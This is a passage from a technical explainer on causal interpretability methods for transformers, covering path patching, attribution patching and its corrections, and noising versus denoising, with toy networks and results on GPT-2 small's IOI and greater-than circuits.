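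Path patching does not show whether the compensation comes from a backup or from erasure. In Rushing and Nanda's example of erasure, the effects are 1 along P's direct route and −0.7 through N, which have the same signs as the effects in BACKUP.

### "Direct" depends on what is frozen

In the previous section, we computed direct effects with every later component held fixed. Wang and colleagues freeze only the attention heads, so they count a path from a head to the logits as direct even if it runs through any number of MLPs. If B in BACKUP were an MLP, run 3 would recompute it, and A's direct effect would be 0.5 instead of 2.

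This choice means that the method cannot separate repair by MLPs or the final normalisation from the "direct" effect, and Rushing and Nanda found a good deal of repair in both places. But it also lets the method detect a head whose output favours the answer only after an MLP has processed it, which a projection onto the logits would miss. For the same reason, the method can detect a gain in direct influence for backup heads 9.0 and 9.7, whose outputs cannot respond to the loss of the name movers.

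### Working backwards through the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues began at the logits, using the final stream as the receiver, and found the name movers and the negative name movers. They then made the name movers' queries the receiver and found the four S-inhibition heads. Patching all four at once moved the name movers' attention away from "Mary" and towards the first "John".

Wang and colleagues repeated this step to find earlier heads. The S-inhibition heads' values depended mainly on two duplicate-token heads and two induction heads, and tracing their keys led to three more heads with less clear-cut attention patterns (0.10, 5.8 and 5.9). Tracing the induction heads' keys led to the previous-token heads 2.2 and 4.11. They found the backup name movers only after removing the name movers and running the search from the logits again.

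Freezing prevents compensation only up to the receiver. Everything after the receiver, including backups, responds normally in run 4. Suppose that in BACKUP the sender is the input s and the receiver is A. In run 4, A gets 0 and outputs 0, B rises to 1.5, and the logit falls by only 0.5, the same misleading figure that ordinary ablation gives. The measured effects of the S-inhibition heads may be too small for this reason, since most of the backup name movers are in layers 10 and 11 and can respond when the name movers' attention is disrupted.

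Run 3 also leaves out the influence of receivers on one another. If 9.9 and 10.0 are both receivers, the input saved for 10.0 doesn't include the change in 9.9's output. Wang and colleagues knew that later name movers depend on earlier ones, so to measure which signals the S-inhibition heads send, they went back to replacing those heads' whole outputs and recomputing the rest of the model.

### Testing a set of paths

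*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended the method from single links to complete paths from input to output. In its formalism, a hypothesis is a list of the paths that matter for a behaviour. The researcher sends the original input down the listed paths and a different input down all the others. If the list is complete, the output should not change.

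Their example is a network with two blocks, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

output = f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x

The input x appears four times, once for each path. Numbering the appearances gives

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

A researcher who thinks that the second block ignores the first block's output would set x₃ to the other input and leave x₀, x₁ and x₂ unchanged. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues do the same for larger networks by copying each component once for every later component that reads its output, until every path has its own copy of the input.

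They measure how much the output changes on average and compare that with the change when no path gets the original input:

proportion explained = 1 − (change with only the unlisted paths patched) / (change with every path patched)

Path patching has been used to study induction, in which a model that has seen "Nathan" earlier in the text completes a later "N" with "athan". In the usual explanation, a previous-token head records at each token which token came before it. An induction head then finds the token whose recorded predecessor matches the current token, and copies it as the prediction. In a two-layer transformer without MLPs, the paths in this explanation accounted for only 28.2 percent of the effect that the model's two induction heads had on its prediction loss.

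Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then added paths in stages. Other first-layer heads also process the token at their own position, and including those paths raised the figure to 48.6 percent. Letting the induction heads match as many as three recent tokens raised it to 55.2 percent. One of the two heads also tends to repeat words from earlier in the text whether or not the preceding words match, and adding the paths for this behavior raised the figure to 73.5 percent. The usual explanation identified the right induction heads but omitted much of the information they use.

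### Two redundant paths that both score zero

Path patching removes the effects of compensation but not those of overdetermination. In EITHER-INPUT, the path from a and the path from b each have an effect of 0 because the other path still supplies the 1 that C needs.

| Network | Path patched alone | Loss | Sum of losses | Loss when both are patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACKUP | A → logit | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
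| | A → B → logit | −1.5 | | |
| EITHER-INPUT | a → C → logit | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| | b → C → logit | 0 | | |
| BOTH-INPUTS | a → C → logit | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| | b → C → logit | 1 | | |

A backwards search like the one that found the IOI circuit would miss both a and b in EITHER-INPUT. It would find C, test what C depends on, get 0 for each input, and stop, so it would never examine anything upstream of a or b.

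Testing sets of paths helps somewhat. A hypothesis that lists neither a's path nor b's fails, because patching both paths changes C to 0. But a hypothesis that lists either one alone gets a perfect score. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge this with the example of a majority vote among identical voters, where any majority fully explains the result. They say their score measures whether a set of paths is sufficient, not whether it is complete, and that they would prefer the shorter list by default.

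The score can also hide components that oppose each other. If one path adds x and another adds −x, patching either one alone changes the output, but patching both with the same second input changes nothing, so a hypothesis may leave out the pair. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues regard this as an advantage because the pair has no net influence, at least on the inputs tested. Omitting such pairs helps someone who wants a compact description of the model's behaviour, but someone who wants to know what each component does would miss cases like the head in gelu-4l whose output later heads erase.

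### How GPT-2 small compares years

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, used path patching on a task that depends on MLPs. They prompted GPT-2 small with unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which sensibly continue with a number above 32. They measured the total probability of the two-digit years after the start year minus the total probability of the others. The model averaged 81.7 percent.

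For the second input, they changed the last two digits of the start year to 01. A component that promotes years after the start year will then promote nearly every year, including many wrong ones. When they patched the direct path from MLP 10 to the logits, layer 11 still received MLP 10's original output. They treated MLPs as separate components, so "direct" has a narrower meaning here than in the IOI study. MLPs 8 to 11 and attention head 9.1 had the largest direct effects.

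To find out which components acted through MLP 10, they had to patch two paths at once, one from MLP 10 straight to the logits and one that continued through MLP 11. They also compared the direct and indirect contributions of the MLPs themselves:

| Component | Drop in performance, direct path to the logits | Drop in performance, paths through later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| MLP 8 | 14% | 39% |
| MLP 9 | 28% | 32% |
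| MLP 10 | 56% | 16% |

MLP 11 has no later MLP to act through. A ranking by direct effect would put MLP 8 far behind MLP 10, although MLP 8 has the largest indirect effect of the three. MLP 8's own output promotes the start year and not the years after it, which fits with it supplying information to later layers. The indirect effects here have the same sign as the direct ones, unlike A's in BACKUP, so on balance the later MLPs use what MLP 10 and the others write and do not compensate when that output is lost.

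Hanna and colleagues then tested the whole circuit, which consisted of the four MLPs and a few attention heads. When the circuit's paths carried the original sentence and all other paths carried the 01 sentence, the score was 72.7 percent, about nine-tenths of the intact model's. When they swapped the two sentences, the score fell to −36.6 percent. A full duplicate of the circuit elsewhere in the model should have prevented this drop. A weaker backup could still exist, because components that receive the 01 sentence actively promote wrong years and could have outweighed it.

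### Path-specific effects and the recanting witness

Path patching measures a *path-specific effect*, a quantity from the theory of causation. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, defined it as the effect one variable has on another along selected routes, with every other route behaving as if the first variable had not changed. In *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects* (2005), Avin, Shpitser and Pearl worked out when experiments can reveal this effect.

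Their example concerns AZT, a drug for AIDS. In their simplified model, AZT can cause pneumonia, which leads patients to take antibiotics, and headaches, which lead them to take painkillers. Everything in the model except the headaches affects survival directly. Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients took only the antibiotics they would have taken without AZT. Pneumonia must then have two values at once, its value with AZT for its direct effect on survival and its value without AZT for its effect on antibiotics.

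Avin and colleagues call such a variable a *recanting witness*, after a witness who changes their story. A variable is a recanting witness if the treatment affects it along a selected route and it then affects the outcome along both a selected route and an excluded one. If there is such a variable, the path-specific effect cannot be worked out even from the results of every possible experiment. If there is none, and no hidden factor affects two of the variables, experiments are enough. The corresponding question about painkillers is answerable because headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so headaches never have to take two values.

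The proof relies on the fact that nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the treatment. For example, two populations could each contain three equally common types of patient. In the first population, treatment gives the condition to the first type and removes it from the other two. In the second, the first type always has the condition, the second type loses it under treatment and the third never has it. Two-thirds of untreated patients and one-third of treated patients have the condition in both populations, so a trial would give the same results in both. But treatment changes every patient in the first population and only a third of patients in the second. A path-specific effect with a recanting witness depends on this difference.

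In a transformer, a head reads the residual stream, but the stream also continues past the head to later layers along a route called a skip connection. To isolate what passes through the head, a researcher has to send one version of the stream's contents into it and a different version around it. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* points out that the architecture therefore guarantees a recanting witness for every component a researcher might patch.

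This does not prevent the calculation for a network because, unlike with a patient, a researcher can run the same network on both inputs and copy activations from one run to the other. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that their procedure exactly computes Pearl's path-specific effect in the special case of a system without randomness.

The result is hard to interpret because patching can give a component a combination of inputs that doesn't otherwise occur. When we patched the route from A through B in BACKUP, B received a signal from the clean input together with A's output from the corrupted one. The logit rose to 3.5, although the network never produces more than 2 on either of its real inputs. This large effect shows how B would respond to that combination, which helps us understand backups, but the network may never behave this way in normal use.

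Mixed signals of this kind are also why path effects often fail to add up. The routes from A in BACKUP do, because they meet only at the logit, which is a plain sum. But if we start from the input s, there are three routes:

- s → A → logit: patching it costs 2.
- s → A → B → logit: patching it costs −1.5.
- s → B → logit: patching it costs 0, because B was already at 0.

The sum is 0.5, but changing s everywhere lowers the logit from 2 to 0, a loss of 2. B compensates for the loss of A only if B still receives its signal from s. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* calls such dependence an interaction and treats it as a quantity to measure. Avin and colleagues mention that experiments can identify path-specific effects in linear models despite a recanting witness. In these models, a change along one route has the same effect whatever the other routes carry.

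We can make the effects add up by switching the paths to the other input one at a time, leaving each one switched, and defining each path's effect as the change at its step. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026), a paper on causal statistics, describes effects defined this way. The effects must sum to the total effect, but each one depends on the order of switching. In BACKUP, the route s → A → B → logit has an effect of −1.5 if we switch it before s → B → logit, and 0 if we switch it afterwards.

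### Too many paths to test

The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. At each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of twelve heads or skip them all, and then go through the MLP or skip it. That makes 13 × 2 = 26 choices per layer and 26¹² paths through the model, or nearly 100 quadrillion, even without distinguishing between token positions or between queries, keys and values. There are fewer than 12,000 pairs of components, so searches usually work backwards one link at a time.

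Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried a search that takes less compute. They patched each head separately, ranked the heads by effect and added them to the hypothesis in that order. On prompts such as "The organization estimates that 50-", where the model should continue with a larger number, two of GPT-2 small's 144 heads accounted for 72.8 percent of the effect and eight for 98 percent. They don't claim that this ordering is optimal. It could be badly wrong when heads are redundant, because heads that can stand in for each other all rank low. The final list could then omit them and still score high.

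Patching even one link at a time takes a lot of compute in larger models, because each sender-receiver pair needs its own runs. Some researchers approximate the effects with gradients. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) instead shortens the list of candidate heads with pruning, which is normally used to make models smaller. It scores each head in two ways, by its weights and activations on the task and by how much its activations differ between clean and corrupted prompts. It then runs an automated form of path patching on the heads that either method keeps.

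Across five tasks and four models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, pruning removed 56 percent of the heads on average before the search began, which reduced the computation by 59.63 to 93.27 percent. With every head outside the circuit set to its corrupted activation, the resulting circuits preserved 70.42 percent of the original logit difference on average, compared with 76.00 percent for circuits from the full search. They contained between 52 and 78 percent of the heads that the full search had found, depending on the task. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the faster search found 19 heads, 18 of which were among the full search's 21, but its circuit preserved 82 percent of the logit difference, compared with 97 percent for the full search's circuit.

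A circuit can omit heads that path patching finds without being wrong. On a task about code documentation, Andersen and colleagues used pruning alone to find a 52-head circuit. It outperformed the 46-head circuit found by path patching, although it lacked more than a quarter of that circuit's heads. They take this as a sign that other circuits can also do the task, as one would expect if some heads are interchangeable.

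Pruning on the difference between clean and corrupted activations can remove backup components before the search begins. In BACKUP, B outputs 0 on both inputs, so its score would be zero and it would be pruned. In EITHER-INPUT, a and b would survive the pruning because each goes from 1 to 0, but path patching would then give both a score of zero. Andersen and colleagues searched only attention heads, so it is also unclear from their results whether the shortcut would work on a task like greater-than if the search included the MLPs, which do most of the computation.

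## Can gradients estimate these effects when components compensate?

Exact patching needs a separate run for every component, and each neuron must be patched separately at every token position. For a 1,024-token prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations to patch (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, *AtP\**, 2024). *Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates all these effects from three passes through the model.

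It uses the *gradient*, which is the rate at which the output would change if an activation changed very slightly. The researcher runs the model forward on the clean prompt and on the corrupted one. A single backward pass through the clean run then gives the gradient for every activation at once, and each component's effect is estimated as

estimated effect = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient

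This is a first-order estimate, meaning it assumes the output keeps changing at its initial rate as the activation changes from its clean value to its corrupted one.

That assumption can be poor. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, scored the connections between components this way. On a task about code documentation, the estimates explained only 27 percent of the variance in the real patching effects. Across three tasks, though, the estimates were better overall than ACDC, an automated search that actually patches the connections, at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand.

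The method fails completely if the metric is KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones. The divergence is at its minimum of 0 in the intact run, so its gradient there is zero and every connection scores 0.

### Gradients in the small networks

In BACKUP, a small increase in A adds the same amount to the logit directly but lowers B by 0.75 times as much, so the gradient of the logit with respect to A is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25. Patching changes A from 2 to 0, so the estimated drop in the logit is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5, the same as ablation gives. If we instead cut the gradient through B by treating B as a constant in the backward pass, the gradient is 1 and the estimated drop is 2, which is A's direct effect.

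| Network | Component | Loss when patched | Estimate, full gradient | Estimate, gradient cut at the later component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACKUP | A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| BACKUP | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EITHER-INPUT | a or b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| BOTH-INPUTS | a or b | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In EITHER-INPUT, C is *saturated*, meaning it is already at its maximum, so a small change in a or b has no effect. Cutting the gradient doesn't help, because a and b affect the logit only through C.

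The estimate of 0.5 for A is perfectly accurate, but the quantity it estimates is not how much A supplies. Kramár and colleagues judge their estimates against real patching, and they acknowledge that compensation may hide further components that their error figures don't count. They also doubt that gradients are needed for direct effects, which researchers can already compute for every component with little computation.

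### When the direct and indirect effects nearly cancel

Compensation also makes the gradient a worse estimate of the effect of patching. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of 5 and an indirect effect of −4, for a total of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 20 percent, the estimated total is 5 − 4.8 = 0.2, a fifth of the true value. A normally tolerable error in one term can therefore push an important neuron far down the ranking.

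This matters because Kramár and colleagues actually patch only the highest-scoring components. Patching them reveals any that scored too high, but not components that were missed because they scored too low.

Their improved method, AtP*, includes a step called *GradDrop* that breaks up the cancellation. It makes one backward pass per layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero, and scores every component again. With L layers, the final score is

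score = (sum of the absolute estimates from all L passes) / (L − 1)

The divisor is L − 1 because one of the passes cuts the component's own layer and gives it an estimate of zero.

If A and B are the only two layers of BACKUP, the two passes estimate A's effect as 0 and 2, and its score is 2. Adding ten layers unrelated to either component would add ten estimates of 0.5, and the score would fall to (0 + 2 + 5)/11, or about 0.64. So in a deep model, GradDrop's score stays close to the total effect and does not recover the direct effect, though it does keep a component's score from vanishing when its direct and indirect effects nearly cancel.

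Kramár and colleagues tested this on Pythia-12B with a prompt that asks for Barcelona's country, patching in activations from the same prompt about Beijing. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of three neurons that plain attribution patching had badly underestimated. For two of them, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, compared with a median of 0.77 among neurons that had any direct effect. At a ratio of 12.2, an error of less than 10 percent in the indirect effect can bring the estimated total effect to zero. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

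Results from three neurons on one pair of prompts are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Cancellation also varies from prompt to prompt, so averaging over many pairs removes much of GradDrop's advantage. For neurons, Kramár and colleagues recommend plain attribution patching when averaging this way.

The other part of AtP* deals with saturated attention. If a head puts nearly all its attention on one position, a slight change to a query or key barely changes the attention weights, even though swapping in the corrupted query or key might change them a lot. AtP* therefore computes the new attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for what comes after them. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two extra forward passes. On the Barcelona prompt, this change accounted for most of the improvement among attention components.

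### Attention scores that can replace each other

Computing the weights exactly does not help when the attended positions are redundant. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) give the example of a head with attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 on three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. The weights come from a softmax over raw attention scores, so ablating the first score moves its weight to the second position. The value there is also 1, so the output doesn't change. Only ablating both scores changes it, which is the EITHER-INPUT pattern inside a single head.

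Let s_j be the attention weight on position j, and let g_j be the gradient of the model's output with respect to that weight. Then

gradient for attention score j = s_j × Σ s_k (g_j − g_k)

where the sum runs over all other positions k. Raising one score takes weight away from the others, so what counts is the difference between the positions' gradients. If the positions carry similar information, these differences are close to zero, even when every g_j is large.

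Edin and colleagues turn this into a bound. Choose a small threshold ε, and suppose that g is the same at every position with a weight above ε. For any such position j, the size of the gradient is then at most

ε × s_j × Σ |g_j − g_k|

with the sum now running only over positions whose weight is ε or less. The smaller the threshold for which the assumption holds, the closer the gradient must be to zero.

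The remedy from Edin and colleagues changes only the backward pass. They recompute the softmax there at a temperature of 2, which halves the scores and so makes the weights more even. For instance, weights of 49.5, 49.5 and 1 percent become about 46.7, 46.7 and 6.6 percent. If the values are again 1, 1 and 0, the gradient for each of the first two scores more than triples because the third position has more weight. They chose this rule by trial, looking for one that approximated the effect of ablating several scores together. On cases from Llama-3.2 1B that they had selected as redundant, it came closer to the joint effect than the ordinary gradient did. They found such cases in every input they examined, though the number depends on the cut-offs they picked.

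They also treat the normalisation divisor as a constant, which removes the rescaling that Rushing and Nanda identified as a source of self-repair, and halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same earlier signal. In BOTH-INPUTS, halving would give a and b a score of 0.5 each, so their scores would add up to 1, the actual logit, instead of 2.

Edin and colleagues tested the combination on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which builds circuits of increasing size from the highest-scoring connections and measures how much of the model's performance they recover. The combination scored 2.13 on average, compared with 0.93 for ordinary attribution patching. The best of the other methods tested in every setting scored 1.56 by averaging gradients over several inputs between the clean and corrupted ones. A score above 1 means that the circuits typically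 outperformed the whole model. This can happen because choosing only connections with positive scores leaves out components that oppose the answer. On the benchmark's other metric, which measures how far a circuit's performance departs from the full model's, the combination was about as good as averaging gradients.

The softmax correction may also have contributed little to the gain. In a different test, Edin and colleagues removed the changes one at a time and scored how well each version identified the input words that mattered. For Llama-3.2 1B on yes-or-no questions, the full method scored 0.69. It scored 0.36 without the constant divisor, 0.45 without the halving, and 0.68 without the softmax correction. Removing the softmax correction lowered the score more in some other settings, but usually less than removing either of the other changes did.

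### Adding the curvature

A gradient estimate goes wrong when the output doesn't follow a straight line between the clean and corrupted activations. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series, which depends on how quickly the gradient itself is changing:

corrected effect = change × gradient + ½ × change² × curvature

For a vector activation, the last term uses the matrix of second derivatives. One extra backward pass gives the required product without computing the whole matrix.

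In BACKUP, the logit as a function of the input s is 2s + 1.5s(1 − s). At s = 1, its slope is 0.5 and its curvature is −3. The first-order estimate of the effect of changing s to 0 is therefore −0.5, but the logit actually falls by 2. The second-order correction adds ½ × 1 × (−3) = −1.5, which makes the estimate exact. The curvature comes from B, further along the network. Zhang and Wang found the same in language models, where the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

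To decide which estimates to correct, they divide the size of the second term by the size of the first. A high value of this *reliability score* means the estimate is unreliable. The score for s is 1.5/0.5 = 3. The score for A is 0, because the logit is linear in A when s is fixed, so the estimate of 0.5 for A is treated as fully reliable and isn't corrected. The score measures agreement with patching one component at a time, so it doesn't detect when a backup has reduced the effect.

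With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 7.0 percent of components in Pythia-410M, 14.9 percent in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19.0 percent in Gemma-2-2B. Correcting only those lowered the median error by 10.1, 23.9 and 30.1 percent. The median probably understates the gain, since it hardly moves when a few very large errors shrink. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a threshold of 0.1 gave 97 percent of the benefit of correcting everything for 28 percent of the compute. However, many of the flagged estimates are not far off. In a separate sample of heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, the 0.3 threshold flagged 89 percent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40 percent of all components, and only 36 percent of those were that far off.

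The correction improved the estimate for head 4.11 in the IOI circuit. The head's true patching effect was 0.765, the seventh largest in the model. Attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th, and the correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. But on IOI in Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot, and the error on the five most important heads rose from 22 to 47 percent. Splitting the change into five smaller steps and correcting each one reduced the error to 18 percent.

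Zhang and Wang also tested Edin and colleagues' method. On the five most important heads, it was significantly less accurate than ordinary attribution patching in 12 of 13 settings. For IOI in GPT-2 small, its error was 55 percent, compared with 18 percent for attribution patching. Some disagreement is expected, because the method is meant to estimate joint effects and Zhang and Wang measured single ones. On the circuit benchmark, the order is reversed. The table compares the two papers in five settings where their scores for ordinary attribution patching agree to within 0.03.

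| Task and model | Attribution patching | Zhang and Wang, five steps | Edin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | 1.19 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| IOI, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.27 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| IOI, Gemma-2-2B | 1.28 | 2.15 | 3.54 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma-2-2B | 1.47 | 1.97 | 2.52 |

So predicting single patches more accurately doesn't necessarily produce better-scoring circuits. Interactions between components could explain this, but Edin and colleagues suggest it could also be because their method better distinguishes helpful connections from harmful ones.

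### Leaving the intact run

Adding more terms to the estimate would not reveal the effects of a and b in EITHER-INPUT, because every derivative of a saturated C is zero. Taking smaller steps doesn't help either if only a moves, because C stays at its ceiling throughout. C drops only when both a and b are low, so no calculation at the intact run can show that they matter.

Averaging gradients while all the components change together can detect these effects. As a and b fall from 1 to 0 at the same rate, their gradients are 0 for the first half of the path and 1 for the second, so each gets a score of 0.5. Zhang and Wang object that this kind of averaging mixes interactions into each component's score, which is a fault if the aim is to predict the effects of single patches. The method still misses B in BACKUP, because B outputs 0 at both ends of the path, and a change of zero gives a score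 of zero whatever the gradient.

Kramár and colleagues patch random sets of components to check for any that AtP* has missed. They include each component in a set with probability p, then compare the average effect of the sets that include a given component with that of the sets that don't. They prove that when components interact in pairs, the result differs from the single-patch effect by p times the sum of that component's interactions, and they treat this difference as a bias. The bias is useful for detecting redundant components. With p = 0.1, a and b would each score 0.1 in EITHER-INPUT and B would score 0.15 in BACKUP, although patching any of them alone has no effect.

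## What changes when a component is restored instead of removed?

Removing a from EITHER-INPUT has no effect because b is still active. In the corrupted run, a, b and C are all 0, so neither a nor b can mask the other's effect. Restoring a to its clean value of 1 in that run raises C to 1 and returns the logit to its clean value. Restoring b instead does the same.

*Denoising* puts a clean activation into a corrupted run. Almost every experiment described so far has used *noising*, which puts a corrupted activation into a clean run. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, noising tests whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) still uses this interpretation. A component can pass either test and fail the other.

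### A circuit and its cross-section

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer raises the logit of "Prize" when it receives both words. The corrupted prompts are random English words. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both word embeddings matter. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head's output or either embedding alone gives the neuron just one of the two words.

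Restoring the neuron is enough because its clean activation came from a run in which everything before it was also clean. Denoising a late component therefore credits it with the effects of all the earlier components that feed it. A set of components that restores the behaviour is a cross-section of the circuit and may leave out most of the circuit. The same is true of paths. In the Nobel example, restoring two paths brings the answer back, but we have to leave three paths clean to keep the answer when we corrupt everything else.

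### Splitting one effect into two

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan and colleagues work out exactly how the two measurements differ. Let Y(x, m) be the output when the model runs on input x and the component under study has the value it takes on input m. Then denoising measures the *pure indirect effect*, or PIE:

PIE = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

Noising measures the *natural indirect effect*, or NIE:

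NIE = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

The difference between them is the *interaction*, INT, so that NIE = PIE + INT. Written out, it has four terms:

INT = Y(clean, clean) − Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted) + Y(corrupted, corrupted)

INT is positive if the component has a larger effect when the rest of the model is processing the clean input, and negative if it has a smaller one.

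The term "natural indirect effect" (NIE) has two meanings. Judea Pearl introduced it in 2001 for the quantity measured in the corrupted run, which is called the PIE here. Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who uses it for the quantity measured in the clean run. They chose this convention because most interpretability researchers use noising.

Denoising A in BACKUP means running the network with s = 0 and setting A to 2. B stays at 0 because its formula multiplies everything by s, so the logit is 2 and the PIE is 2. Noising A gives 0.5, as before. INT is 2 − 2 − 1.5 + 0 = −1.5.

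| Network | Component | PIE (restored) | NIE (removed) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACKUP | A | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| BACKUP | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| EITHER-INPUT | a or b | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| EITHER-INPUT | C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| BOTH-INPUTS | a or b | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| BOTH-INPUTS | C | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In EITHER-INPUT, the direct effects, path effects and clean-run gradients of a and b were all 0, but denoising gives each component an effect of 1. In BOTH-INPUTS, however, denoising misses two components that ordinary ablation detects.

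A's PIE equals its direct effect. We froze B to measure the direct effect. When we denoise A, B can respond but doesn't, because it has no signal to pass on. A backup that could work without the information missing from the corrupted prompt would already be active in the corrupted run, and restoring A would switch it off. The PIE would then be too low, just as the NIE is.

B scores 0 on both measures because its output is 0 on both inputs, which leaves nothing to restore. Restoring B's *input* reveals its effect. If we run the network with s = 0 but send the clean value s = 1 to B alone, then A is 0, B is 1.5 and the logit is 1.5. Denoising can therefore detect a dormant backup if the researcher patches the connection into the backup rather than the backup's output.

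Comparing removal with restoration also helps distinguish erasure from backup, which look the same when we subtract the total effect from the direct effect. In Rushing and Nanda's example of erasure, N cancels 0.7 of the 1 that P adds, so removing P lowers the output by 0.3. Restoring P in a corrupted run raises the output by 0.3, because N responds in the same way there. INT is therefore 0, whereas it is −1.5 for A in BACKUP. This comparison works only if N's response to P doesn't depend on anything else that differs between the prompts.

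### The name movers, restored one at a time

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured all three quantities for every head in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. The corrupted prompt in each pair has the same template but three different names, so no name occurs twice. They used corrupted prompts instead of Wang and colleagues' mean ablation because PIE and INT are undefined without a real corrupted input, and no input produces the mean activation. The table shows some of the circuit's 26 heads, with each head's rank among all 144 from the most positive effect to the most negative.

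| Head | Group | PIE | INT | NIE | PIE rank | NIE rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
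| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate-token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | Previous-token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

The three name movers have the three highest PIEs in the model. Restoring head 9.9 alone raises the logit difference by 2.575, but removing it from the intact model lowers the difference by only 0.294. Head 9.6 has a negative NIE for the same reason that removing it raised the logit difference when Wang and colleagues knocked out the name movers in turn. But its PIE is the second largest, which is consistent with the other evidence that it copies the right name.

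Backups may not explain all of 9.9's interaction. On the clean prompt, the negative name movers can attend to "Mary" and push its logit back down. The corrupted prompt normally doesn't contain "Mary", so they probably counteract 9.9's restored output less there. This prompt-dependent erasure makes INT negative, just as a backup does.

Five of the eight backup name movers have a negative INT, so they appear to matter less when we remove them than when we restore them. These five rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE, and keeping only the top 26 heads by NIE would exclude two of them, 9.0 and 10.2. The other three don't follow this pattern. Head 11.2, for example, attends mostly to the first "John" and lowers the logit difference by about 0.36 on either measure.

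Ranking by PIE misses different heads. The top 26 heads by NIE include all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads, while the top 26 by PIE include only 5.5 of them. These heads signal that a name has been repeated and where. If the corrupted prompt is about Alice, Bob and Carol, for example, restoring that signal can change which of those three names the name movers copy, but it can hardly change the logits of "Mary" and "John". The heads' contribution depends on other heads also processing the clean prompt, so nearly all of it appears as INT.

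These are average PIEs over 1,000 prompt pairs, so they are precise, but they are a poor guide to what a head does on any one prompt. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the PIE across pairs is larger than the average.

### Why similar prompts hide the interaction

How much the two rankings differ depends on the corrupted prompt. In GPT-2 small, their rank correlation across all heads was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the corrupted prompt only changes one word from singular to plural. For IOI, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used three new ones. For the greater-than task, it was 0.513. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found even less agreement in larger models. The correlation was only 0.10 for GPT-2 XL on the greater-than task and 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on IOI with new names. A rank correlation weights the order of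 heads that barely matter as heavily as the order of those that matter most, so the results for individual heads are more informative. Still, in most of these comparisons, one ranking is a poor substitute for the other.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove why the distance between prompts matters. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two inputs, and δ_B the change in everything that goes around the component to later layers. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the stream, averaged over the region spanned by the four runs. Then

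INT = δ_M · H · δ_B

|INT| ≤ (size of δ_M) × (size of δ_B) × (greatest curvature in the region)

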